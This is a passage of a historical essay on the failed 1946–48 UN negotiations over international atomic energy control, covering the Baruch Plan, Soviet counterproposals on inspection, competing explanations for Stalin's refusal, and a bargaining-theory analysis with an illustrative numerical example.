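On 31 July Gromyko told a private meeting that other delegates had misunderstood him about punishment. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reports him as saying that the Security Council could also impose sanctions on violators. A permanent member could still have vetoed sanctions against itself. Gromyko added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

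### Moscow accepts inspection in principle

The French delegate, Alexandre Parodi, suggested asking the Commission's scientists whether effective control was possible. In early October they reported that they could find no scientific reason to think it was impossible. Wu recounts that the Soviet member accepted the conclusions but called them "hypothetical and conditional" because the Americans had supplied most of the information, which he considered incomplete.

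On 12 October the physicist Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenty Beria, who was in charge of the Soviet bomb programme. He urged them to take a more active stance in the Commission instead of what he called "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification, according to the Wilson Center.

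On 22 October a Soviet delegate in New York said that his country could easily take part in a world inventory of uranium and thorium, because the state owned all its minerals. Other delegates asked whether an international body would carry out the inventory. After some delay, Gromyko replied that the Soviet delegation considered national control sufficient.

Within a week his superiors had taken a different position. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov addressed the General Assembly and proposed a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as its most important task. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that if one side used atomic bombs, the other might respond with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

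American delegates objected that Molotov had offered no international control. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a point calling for permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that conventional arms and atomic energy should have separate inspectors, because inspectors for conventional arms would be needed only for a time and those for atomic energy permanently. Molotov also accepted that no country should have a veto over the inspectors' daily work.

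This was a real change from July, when Gromyko had played down inspection. But Stalin had approved inspection only in principle, and Soviet delegates still could not say which sites inspectors might enter, how often they would come, or whether they could look for undeclared plants.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

Molotov's disarmament proposal worried the American delegation. Shils explains that the delegation feared a long delay if the Assembly considered atomic and conventional weapons together, and also feared a census of armaments that would include the American bombs. Baruch responded by pressing for an early report from the Commission, and on 13 November its members agreed to send one to the Security Council by the end of the year.

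A few days earlier, Baruch's deputy Hancock and a staff member, Franklin Lindsay, had discussed the report with Acheson. *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. Franklin A. Lindsay* (Lindsay, 1946) describes a document that all twelve members could have accepted. It would have listed the points of agreement and then set out the American and Soviet positions side by side. The Soviet government would not have had to reject the American plan in public, which might have made it easier to change its position later.

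Baruch chose confrontation. On 5 December he submitted findings and recommendations that included the American principles, among them the demand that permanent members agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Baruch's text rejected a separate ban on atomic weapons, on the ground that a ban could protect nobody unless the same treaty also set up inspection and control. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate and said he needed more time to study the proposals.

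Several of Baruch's supporters disliked being hurried. The Chinese delegate said he would vote for the resolutions but thought a unanimous decision might be desirable. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada warned, much as Lippmann had in June, that using force against a great power meant war with or without a veto. Baruch offered to keep the veto for all violations except those the treaty could define in advance. The French and Canadians were not impressed, and the offer would not have satisfied Gromyko, since Baruch's own list of violations already covered the serious cases.

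The Commission voted at Lake Success, New York, at 3.27 p.m. on 30 December (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). Ten members voted for the report: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the same result home that evening.

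Some accounts date the vote to 31 December, probably because the report was due at the Security Council that day. The Commission, where no country had a veto, adopted the report, and the Soviet veto came only in June 1948, in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the 1946 vote in the Council and say that people understood the two abstentions as an effective veto.

Gromyko had opened the meeting in English and handed out copies of his statement, which was unusual for a Soviet delegate. His three main objections were that the report did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, that it overrode the veto, and that it did not make the ban the first step. He asked the Commission to go through Baruch's proposals again item by item. The Australians complained that this would throw away six months' work and take everyone back to the end of June.

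In the same speech, however, he called it "indisputable" that control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". According to Shils, this was further than he had ever gone towards control without a veto. Oscar Lange, the Polish delegate, praised the Commission's work and said he was abstaining because the great powers had not agreed. Even the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, who seldom disagreed with the Americans, had hoped that different wording on the veto might win everyone's acceptance. Such wording might have won over Poland, but it would hardly have settled whether the ban or the controls should come first, on which Gromyko had not changed his position at all.

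### From management to periodic inspection

For about two weeks in early 1947, the Soviet Union seemed to be moving closer to the American plan. On 18 February Gromyko proposed twelve amendments to the Commission's report. One called for international "inspection, supervision and management" of all existing plants that made fissionable material, as soon as the treaties took effect. Shils reads this as clearly implying acceptance of international management, the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The word "existing" makes the proposal look less generous, since all the large plants were American. The Soviet Union had started its first experimental reactor only in the week before the December vote.

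The opening did not last. On 5 March, in his speech defending Soviet control of the Soviet economy, Gromyko called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and ten days later he revised his own amendment. He still favoured inspection, but when other delegates asked whether inspectors could search for secret plants, he said the treaty would have to define that. When they asked whether the inspectors would come from different countries, he said they would be "under international authority". He agreed to take the question in writing, but four days later he ruled it out of order.

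The Soviet government finally answered many of these questions on 11 June 1947. It proposed an International Control Commission made up of the same states as the existing Commission. Its inspectors, chosen from many countries, would cover every stage from the mine to the reactor. They could enter any facility involved, weigh and analyse its materials, check its accounts and stocks, and demand explanations from its government. They would inspect periodically and carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. The new body would do its own research on peaceful uses and advise countries that asked for help, but it would not own or manage anything.

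Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that this deserved to be called a plan. He thought that it would have had great influence a year earlier and that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

The majority found several faults in the Soviet proposal. In August Cadogan sent Gromyko questions about it, and Gromyko replied on 5 September. He explained that "periodic" inspections did not mean inspections at fixed intervals, but that inspectors would normally visit only the plants that governments had declared. A special investigation could begin if a government's reports looked suspicious, if the accounts did not match the material on hand, or if inspectors reported suspicious activity.

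Shils thought these triggers would seldom work. Inspectors who saw only declared plants would have little chance of noticing an undeclared one. The accounts would not reliably reveal a theft from a declared plant either, because nobody can measure exactly how much fissionable material a large plant should produce. Some is lost in waste or sticks to the equipment, so a government could take a small amount without exceeding the normal error in the accounts. Inspectors stationed permanently in the plant would have had a better chance of noticing, but the Soviet representative ruled out continuous inspection because it would amount to management. If inspectors did find a violation, they could only make recommendations to governments and the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

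The Soviet system was, in its details, the one that Lilienthal's consultants had considered and rejected at the start of 1946. Most Western delegates had come to share the consultants' view that nations should not run dangerous plants. They held only a few meetings on the Soviet proposals while they worked out the American scheme in detail. Goldschmidt, one of these delegates, later decided that they had neglected a good plan in pursuit of a better one, and that the Soviet Union never again offered to open so much of its territory.

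His regret is understandable, but the offer was very hard to test because the ban had to be signed and in force before governments concluded the treaty on inspection. The United States would still have had to disarm first. Goldschmidt himself suspects that the Soviet leaders felt safe making the offer for this reason, but he still thinks the majority could have used it as a basis for talks and sought a compromise on the timetable later.

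### The deadlock of 1948

The Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report, and only Poland abstained. The majority then agreed in December 1947 to look at the Soviet proposals again, and experts from Britain, Canada, China and France wrote a joint statement on them, which Goldschmidt helped draft. The experts concluded that the Soviet scheme would not prevent the diversion of material, could not effectively detect secret plants, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected that the Soviet Union would not set up "even such a feeble scheme of control" until all atomic weapons were gone. On 5 April 1948 the majority rejected the proposals by nine votes to two. By then Ukraine, a Soviet republic with its own seat at the United Nations, had replaced Poland as the Soviet Union's ally on the Commission.

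On 17 May, after more than 200 meetings, the Commission reported that further talks at its level would be useless. The Soviet side wanted to continue, and the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, opposed the suspension when the UN Security Council debated it. Gromyko had already told the Council that control made no sense until governments had decided what it was for, and that its only purpose could be to enforce a ban. He dismissed the objection that a country might break the ban, saying that this was true of any treaty. He was right, but breaking the ban was more dangerous than breaking a trade agreement because it could allow a country to destroy another country's cities.

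After the Soviet veto of 22 June, the dispute moved to the General Assembly. There the Soviet Union at last dropped its demand that the ban come first and proposed that the two treaties be signed and take effect at the same time. This answered one of the majority's complaints, but inspection still might not be working by the time the bombs had to be destroyed, and the Soviet delegates had not improved their proposals for inspection. The Assembly endorsed the majority's plan on 4 November.

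### Negotiating for an audience

Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda. They add that historians think the Soviet Union made the Gromyko proposal for the same purpose, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

Some American officials were thinking about world opinion from the start. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, cabled from Moscow on 26 June that Gromyko's proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and meant to seize the moral leadership. He suggested "boldly recapturing moral ascendancy" with an offer to discuss all weapons, provided that inspectors could move freely through every country's military sites and arms factories. If Moscow refused, the world would see how little its professions meant. But Smith added that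 the United States should make the offer only if it was sincere, and Doyle told Acheson that one State Department office doubted Washington wanted such inspection at home.

Zaidi and Dafoe's "only" is too strong for 1946. At a meeting in November, Hancock and Lindsay were still looking for a form of report that would let the Soviet government change its mind. At the same meeting, Acheson and Hancock agreed to attack Molotov's disarmament proposal directly by arguing that his government could not be sincere. They were trying both to keep an agreement possible and to win the public argument. Baruch's insistence on a vote in December helped their public case but made an agreement less likely.

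The evidence from 1948 is much plainer. *The Department of State to the British Embassy*, a secret U.S. State Department paper of 7 August 1948, explains how American officials wanted to handle the coming Assembly debate. They called the majority's atomic record "their strongest point in the security field". They thought the Soviets were better at general propaganda, so they wanted to keep the debate to the Commission's detailed proposals. They also wanted to give less attention to conventional arms, where the majority's record was weaker, and worried that the Soviets might shift the blame for the deadlock. However, the Commission had already declared the talks a failure by then, so the paper is poor evidence of what Washington had wanted in 1946.

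The Soviet government also tried to control how the public saw the talks. Smith noted that two days after Gromyko's first speech, Soviet newspapers quoted most of it and reported that six governments had approved the American proposals, but had not yet told readers what those proposals were. Skobeltsyn had complained about how the Soviet position appeared, and Molotov asked for a point on inspection because the Americans were criticising him for not having one. The historian David Holloway, who introduces the cables for the Wilson Center, concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. He thinks it made sense for them to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative.

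The Soviet alternative was often incoherent, though, which propaganda does not explain very well. A government that cared only about appearances would hardly have accepted international management in February and denounced it in March, or left its delegate unable to say who the inspectors would be. Shils attributed much of this to late and incomplete instructions from Moscow. He had no access to the Soviet records, but the February amendments do look more like confusion than a plan.

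Shils also criticised his own side, the Americans and their allies, for never working out a shorter timetable in which the United States would have given up its bombs while other countries came under control. He doubted that Moscow would have accepted one, but thought that even a refusal would have shown Americans that they had done everything they could.

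## Why the Soviet Union refused

Shils could only guess how Moscow would have answered a better offer. Historians have since seen some of Stalin's papers, and they still disagree about how much the American terms mattered. There are five main explanations of the refusal, and each leads one to expect different behaviour from the Soviet government:

- The plan would have kept the American monopoly in place for years. If this was the main reason, an offer to end the monopoly early should have interested Moscow.
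- Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the terms. If so, he should have pressed on with the bomb programme whatever happened at the United Nations.
- Inspection would have opened a closed country and shown an enemy what to bomb. Moscow should then have resisted foreign inspectors under any plan, even after the monopoly ended.
- Disputes over Europe and Iran had destroyed trust. Soviet policy on the bomb should then have hardened as the disputes got worse.
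- American terms, above all those Baruch added, spoiled a real chance. Moscow should then have been more open to the parts of the plan that came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### The Soviet bomb programme

The Soviet Union had only a small atomic project before Hiroshima. In October 1941 a spy passed Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible, but the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap. Stalin ordered research in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov led it. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more.

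On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. It set up a special committee and an organisation to manage the new plants. The bomb was "Problem Number One" in internal documents. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of the country, yet by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project.

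In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium for its atomic programme. Its scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany, and most of the uranium for the early programme came from Eastern Europe. The Baruch Plan's survey of ore would therefore have begun with the material the Soviet programme found hardest to get. If the Authority had taken over the German mines, it might have stopped the programme even without finding any Soviet laboratories.

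Espionage also saved the Soviet Union time. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

While Gromyko was arguing with Baruch in 1946, Soviet leaders may have believed that they were a year or so from having a bomb. That would have given them less reason to make sacrifices for a treaty that would remove American bombs. Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date, and problems with plutonium production later closed a reactor for a year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, much sooner than most Americans expected but about two years later than Moscow had planned.

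### Would Stalin have given it up?

The best evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms is that he ordered the crash programme almost ten months before Baruch spoke. On 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created the Commission, he met Kurchatov at the Kremlin for an hour. Kurchatov's notes, excerpted in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), record that Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale", told him not to look for the cheapest methods, and wanted to reward the scientists with cars and country houses. The excerpts do not mention the United Nations.

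In November 1945, the same month that Truman, Attlee and King offered to share basic science, Beria's intelligence officers sent the Soviet physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with a list of technical questions for Bohr. Holloway, writing in the same issue of the bulletin, concludes that Bohr told him nothing beyond what the American government had already published.

Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He began his book sympathetic to Bohr's hope that an early and frank approach could lead to cooperation, but had given up that hope by the end. Bohr wanted the two governments to see the bomb as a common threat. Holloway finds it very hard to imagine Stalin seeing it that way, and adds that Truman didn't either.

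Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reached a similar view in a 2008 book drawing on both American and Soviet archives. According to Bischof's review, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), they argue that Stalin gave international control a "semblance of cooperation" because he could use the Soviet veto to halt it in the Security Council. Another review, Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), concludes that surrendering weapons to an international authority would have been unacceptable to Moscow whatever tactics Washington had used.

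Gromyko said much the same about forty years after the talks. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center takes this remark from a biography that Gromyko's son published in 2009. Holloway warns that Gromyko's own memoirs need careful handling, but Gromyko had no obvious reason to mislead anyone here, because the remark makes his 1946 proposals look insincere.

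Gromyko added, however, that Stalin understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". He may have meant that Stalin would have refused any bargain, or that Stalin insisted on a bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs.

The crash programme is ambiguous in the same way, because a government that hoped for a treaty but could not count on one would also have kept building, as the United States did. The programme shows how much Stalin wanted a bomb while the Americans had one. It is weaker evidence of what he would have done if they had offered to disarm first under inspection, an offer he never received.

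### The charge of monopoly

When Molotov charged on 29 October 1946 that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, he was speaking on a subject he had already discussed with Stalin. Two days earlier he had cabled Stalin, who used the code name Druzhkov, that he would speak about the veto, the atomic bomb and disarmament, as they had discussed. Somebody wrote on the copy in the Digital Archive (1946) that Stalin agreed. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, Molotov called the plan egotistical in the speech and said that no country could keep a monopoly, because nobody could lock a scientific question in a drawer.

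The charge was fair for the transition, when the United States would have kept its bombs while other countries opened their mines, but not for the end of the process, when no nation would have had any bombs.

It is less clear whether the monopoly was the real reason for the refusal. Soviet delegates argued about the American bombs more persistently than about anything else. But they also objected to the Authority itself, and that objection would still have applied if the United States had given up all its bombs. Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, wrote in 1946 that any international controlling body would in reality probably be American (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe).

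The Gromyko proposal does not help to settle whether the Soviet Union refused because it objected to the American monopoly or because it was building a bomb in secret. The proposal would have ended the monopoly within three months of taking effect, but it would also have left Soviet laboratories free of foreign inspectors, so it is consistent with both motives.

According to Holloway, Soviet policy had two priorities, to build a bomb as fast as possible and to deprive the United States of any diplomatic advantage from its own. Complaining about an American monopoly served the second whether or not Stalin thought the plan unfair. The fear behind the complaint also had some basis. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, write that American policymakers expected the monopoly to give them coercive power in diplomacy. Byrnes was one of them until he found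 that it did not sway Molotov.

### Inspectors in a closed state

Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed a great deal about the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this one of the basic obstacles to agreement. They find it hard to imagine an arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence.

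Part of the threat was military. An attacker could use inspectors' reports on Soviet mines and plants to choose targets, and some prominent Americans, including the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Eliot wrote too late to influence the refusal, but his book shows how easily a Soviet planner could have imagined an attack guided by the inspectors' reports.

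Stalin does not seem to have expected an attack soon, however. Holloway points out that Stalin saw the Americans demobilising and thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away, after Germany and Japan had recovered. He therefore probably did not refuse the plan in 1946 out of panic about an air raid. Keeping the locations of mines secret was still just as valuable, since the mines would be in the same places twenty years later.

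The threat was also political. Shils argued in 1948 that the Soviet leaders distrusted their own citizens, whom they had taught that life was worse everywhere else. Millions of Soviet soldiers had just seen other countries, and the government was campaigning against Western influence to counter the effect. Foreign geologists and factory managers would have carried information out of the country and might have given the people they met a different idea of life abroad.

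What happened after 1949 supports this explanation. If Stalin had refused inspectors only to protect an unfinished bomb, his government could have accepted them once it had tested one. Bischof notes that the Soviets did not want inspections later in the Cold War either. They first agreed to regular inspections on their own soil in 1987, as part of a treaty to eliminate nuclear missiles, when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the country in other ways.

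In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspections that would have let foreigners into atomic plants. This is the main evidence against the view that it refused the Baruch Plan to keep inspectors out. But the visits would have been mostly limited to declared plants, and a ban on atomic weapons had to come first, so Stalin may have thought he could tolerate the inspections or that they would never take place.

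### Quarrels elsewhere

Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), saw the deadlock as a symptom of mutual distrust, with neither government willing to take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe write that disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made Americans more suspicious of the Soviet Union from 1945 onwards, and that Truman's decision to cancel lend-lease, the wartime aid programme, may have encouraged Moscow to act independently.

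In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, before the crisis over Iran, the Long Telegram and Churchill's speech in Missouri. The quarrels of 1946 therefore cannot have given him the idea of building a bomb, though they probably made him less willing to compromise.

Distrust better explains the American terms. Craig and Radchenko argue that after the news of the Canadian spy ring, Truman could not seriously advocate sharing atomic secrets with a government that was stealing them. Times Higher Education reports their view that supporting a scheme that relied on trusting Moscow would have been "political suicide" for him. They also suspect that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, leaked the spy story to the press to wreck international control. Herken thinks espionage had less effect on American policy than they claim.

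If Craig and Radchenko are right, the Soviet bomb programme damaged the talks in two ways. It gave Stalin an alternative to a treaty, and the spying that supported it helped shape the American terms he refused.

### Did Baruch spoil a real chance?

Many accounts attribute the Soviet refusal to the veto. OSTI describes the Soviet Union as unwilling to give up its veto power, but also reports that the official Soviet reason for abstaining in December 1946 was that Baruch's proposal did not prohibit the bomb.

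Craig and Radchenko are harder on the Americans. In a passage that Bischof quotes, they write that the Baruch Plan "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept. The foreword to Wu's 1972 study calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Both descriptions have some merit, because Lilienthal's consultants were serious and Baruch's team was much less flexible. Zaidi and Dafoe, again following Herken, write that Baruch and his associates wanted a deal only if it required no substantial compromise from the United States.

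Craig and Radchenko think the American offer was insincere, but they also think Stalin would have turned down a sincere one. So even if they are right about American insincerity, it does not explain why Moscow refused.

The best argument that the negotiators missed a chance for agreement comes from the first five weeks. Shils recalled that delegates were optimistic after Gromyko's opening speech, which had at least left room for a control system. It seemed possible that the Americans would drop the most offensive part of their demand about the veto and that the Soviet Union would accept most of the proposed Authority in return. The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the discussion on to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but Baruch's delegation kept pressing its case on the veto.

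On 24 July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in their present form, "either as a whole or in separate parts". This rejected the Authority's ownership of dangerous plants as well as Baruch's punishments. The Soviet government had had the Acheson–Lilienthal Report since the end of March and had shown no interest in it. Shils suspected that nobody in Moscow had studied it carefully. The Soviet Union's brief acceptance of international management in February 1947 suggests that it was more open to the idea, but Gromyko withdrew the acceptance within weeks, although the Americans had not made their terms harsher.

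Shils still thought the Americans should have given way on the veto, if only to show that they had tried everything.

If there was a better moment, it was probably before Baruch's appointment. Holloway is struck that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments talked only about setting up the Commission and never about what the bomb meant for them. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that the United States had an atomic bomb, that it knew the Soviet Union was working on one, and that they would need to talk about it after the war. He thinks this might have made the bomb less damaging to relations between the two countries, though he concedes that Stalin might have taken it as a threat and does not claim that it would have stopped the Soviet programme.

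According to the Wilson Center, Ambassador Smith told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in November 1946 that Truman was interested in atomic control, and that he would like to see Stalin when Stalin returned from the Black Sea resort of Sochi. By then Baruch was already pressing the Commission for a vote.

### What "overdetermined" means

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing one or two of the many obstacles would not have produced an agreement. Better-informed officials, a more tactful delegate or a clearer process would probably not have been enough.

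According to some accounts, there were also obstacles in Washington. Many officials supported international control only weakly, because they wanted the bomb to make up for a shrinking army and expected to stay ahead of the Soviet Union for years. Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Shils thought most politically interested Americans sincerely wanted control in 1946, but he suspected that they might have withdrawn their support once they saw what it involved. The plan might therefore still have failed if the Soviet Union had signed.

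Only a very different history, in Zaidi and Dafoe's view, might have led to control. They suggest several possibilities:

- The Soviet Union might have settled for being the junior power. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia might have clashed less.
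- They might have been equal in both conventional and atomic strength, which would have made an even exchange easier to find.
- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead and feared an arms race more.
- The United States might have halted the Soviet programme by attacking it or threatening to.

The last of these would have been control by conquest or blackmail, which is hardly the agreement Lilienthal's consultants had in mind. The others are large changes, but some are more plausible than others, since the death of a man in his sixties would have been an ordinary event.

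Calling the refusal "overdetermined" also suggests more certainty than the evidence allows. The term applies when each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce the result. Here the causes depended on one another, as Zaidi and Dafoe recognise. American secrecy encouraged Soviet spying, the spying hardened American opinion, and both governments cited the other's behaviour as a reason to keep building. Breaking that cycle early might have reduced several obstacles at once. Stalin's wish for a bomb is the best candidate for a cause sufficient by itself, but the case for it depends on judging what he would have done in circumstances that never arose.

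### What the Soviet records leave open

Good observers have misread Soviet motives by inferring them from Soviet behaviour. Shils concluded from the delays and contradictions in Gromyko's statements that Soviet leaders did not understand the bomb's importance. He thought they distrusted American newspapers and might have reasoned that a weapon the Americans were ready to give up could not be very powerful. He also assumed that spies' reports never reached them.

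The archives have shown that he was wrong. By the time he wrote, Stalin had been giving the bomb the highest priority for almost three years. Before the Potsdam conference, Beria had received agents' reports that the Americans were about to test a plutonium device, and he probably passed them on. Craig and Radchenko found that Soviet military intelligence had two agents collecting samples in Hiroshima and Nagasaki before American investigators arrived.

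Historians now have much better evidence than Shils had, but it is uneven. Soviet diplomats had little freedom, so their speeches show what they were instructed to say but not why. The cables between Molotov and Stalin are more private, but they are mostly about resolutions and wording. In the cables that the Wilson Center describes, the two men discuss how to present the Soviet position, not whether to give up the bomb programme in exchange for a treaty.

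Even a secret cable to Stalin was not necessarily candid. In an exchange Holloway describes, Stalin accused Molotov of being too soft on the West and told his colleagues that showing fear would only invite more intimidation. After that, Molotov had good reason to sound firm whatever he privately thought. Kurchatov's notes have a similar weakness, because he wrote them as a loyal subordinate. They begin by mentioning Stalin's great love for Russia and Lenin.

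There may be better evidence that nobody has released. Holloway wrote in 1994 that the most important collections on nuclear policy under Stalin were still closed. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on nuclear questions from the 1950s, wrote in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that a significant proportion of the documents, in Russia and abroad, still awaited declassification. The Stalin papers that the Wilson Center published in 2020 filled part of the gap, but they come mostly from the last three months of 1946, more than a year after Stalin had decided to build a bomb.

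### Security, status and control

Stalin could have wanted a bomb, or refused inspectors, for several reasons, and each would have called for a different American offer.

Security is the most familiar explanation for the refusal. Stalin was preparing for a war in the 1960s or 1970s, and invested in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb. A treaty could have met this concern only if he believed that the Americans would really disarm and could not quickly rearm. Craig and Radchenko doubt that any treaty could have given either side such confidence. In Times Higher Education's summary of their argument, neither state could accept even a one per cent chance that the other would cheat.

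Stalin also wanted the Soviet Union to be recognized as the equal of the United States, a central theme of Radchenko's later book *To Run the World* (2024). According to The Moscow Times' *Sergey Radchenko's To Run the World Shortlisted for Pushkin House Book Prize* (2025), Radchenko argues that Stalin at first hoped to cooperate with the other great powers, and was ready to pass up some chances to expand if they accepted the Soviet Union as legitimate. A commission in which small states could outvote Moscow was a poor way to offer such recognition. The direct approach that Stimson recommended in September 1945 would have suited Stalin better.

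The desire for status did not necessarily favour agreement, though, because a bomb was itself a mark of rank. Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Having said that, he could not easily appear to bargain out of fear. Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the size of the American arsenal, mainly because they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals. Texas National Security Review's *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower* (2024), a discussion of Radchenko's book, adds that Soviet leaders had trouble reconciling their wish to run the world with the United States and their wish to lead the communist movement against it.

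The Soviet leaders' desire to keep control over their own territory, people and economy was the hardest motive to satisfy. According to The Moscow Times's summary of Radchenko, Stalin's hope of cooperation soon gave way to a belief that every concession was a sign of weakness, and he came to prefer control to legitimacy if he could not have both. Washington could have offered him more recognition by talking to him directly, and more security by giving up its bombs sooner. But it could not have offered him a system of international control that kept foreigners out of the Soviet Union, because without inspectors the Americans would have had no way of knowing whether he was building a bomb.

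## The refusal as a bargaining problem

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have given up his bomb programme. But the talks could have failed even if both governments had wanted a world without atomic bombs. Each side's plan required the other to weaken itself first and trust that the remaining steps would follow, and no court or police force could have made either government keep its promises.

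### Promises nobody can enforce

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when war is costly for both sides. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the war produces and saved the lives and the money. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to do so. They may know things about their own strength or determination that the other side does not, and have an incentive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one would have an incentive to break it.

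He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers in a place without an effective sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but neither can trust the other's promise of peace, because each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to deal with each other again often keep their word to avoid retaliation, but a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

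Shifts in power create a similar difficulty between states. A rising state may promise to be moderate, but once it is stronger it can get more by demanding more. Its declining rival may therefore attack early because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rising state ever to attack. In Fearon's account, this can happen even when neither state is mistaken about the other's motives or unusually greedy.

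Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power must be for bargaining to break down. A state cannot credibly promise to keep less than it could get by fighting. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and fighting now would get the declining state 60 and the rising state 30, with the remaining 10 lost in the war. If the rising state will soon be able to get 60 by fighting, it cannot credibly promise to leave the declining state more than about 40. The declining state therefore does better to fight now, although peace would have saved 10. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides save by avoiding a conflict, and too fast for them to adjust.

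Fearon and Powell were explaining wars, but the alternative to agreement in 1946 was an arms race. Their reasoning still applies, because an arms race also costs both sides a great deal and an enforceable treaty could have spared them the expense.

In 1939, according to Fearon, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, but they fought one that winter. In 1946 Stalin was on the other side of a similar commitment problem, because the Americans were asking him to give up control of his uranium and trust them not to take advantage.

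### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured what either government thought an agreement was worth. A leading state has atomic bombs and a weaker state does not. The weaker state values the possible outcomes as follows:

- building its own bomb: 70;
- completed disarmament, in which nobody has bombs: M = 90;
- the peaceful benefits of the plan, such as reactors and isotopes: B = 10;
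- a halt midway: 0, because it has stopped its own programme and opened its mines while the leader still has bombs.

The weaker state thinks the leader will complete the plan with probability p. If a halt also ends the peaceful benefits, joining is worth p(M + B), and the weaker state accepts when

p(M + B) ≥ 70.

Since M + B is 100, p must be at least 0.7. A state that put the chance of completion at 60 per cent would refuse even though it valued the completed plan well above a bomb of its own, so its refusal would not prove that it preferred the bomb.

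The leader might try to make up for the doubt by offering more benefits. At p = 0.2, however, B would have to reach 260, which is 26 times the original offer and nearly three times the value of disarmament. The offer has to be this large because the weaker state doubts the benefits as much as the disarmament, and so counts only a fifth of the benefits' value.

If the benefits survive a halt, the weaker state can count all of them, and the condition becomes

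pM + B ≥ 70.

At p = 0.2, B = 52 is now enough. The table gives the benefits needed at other levels of confidence.

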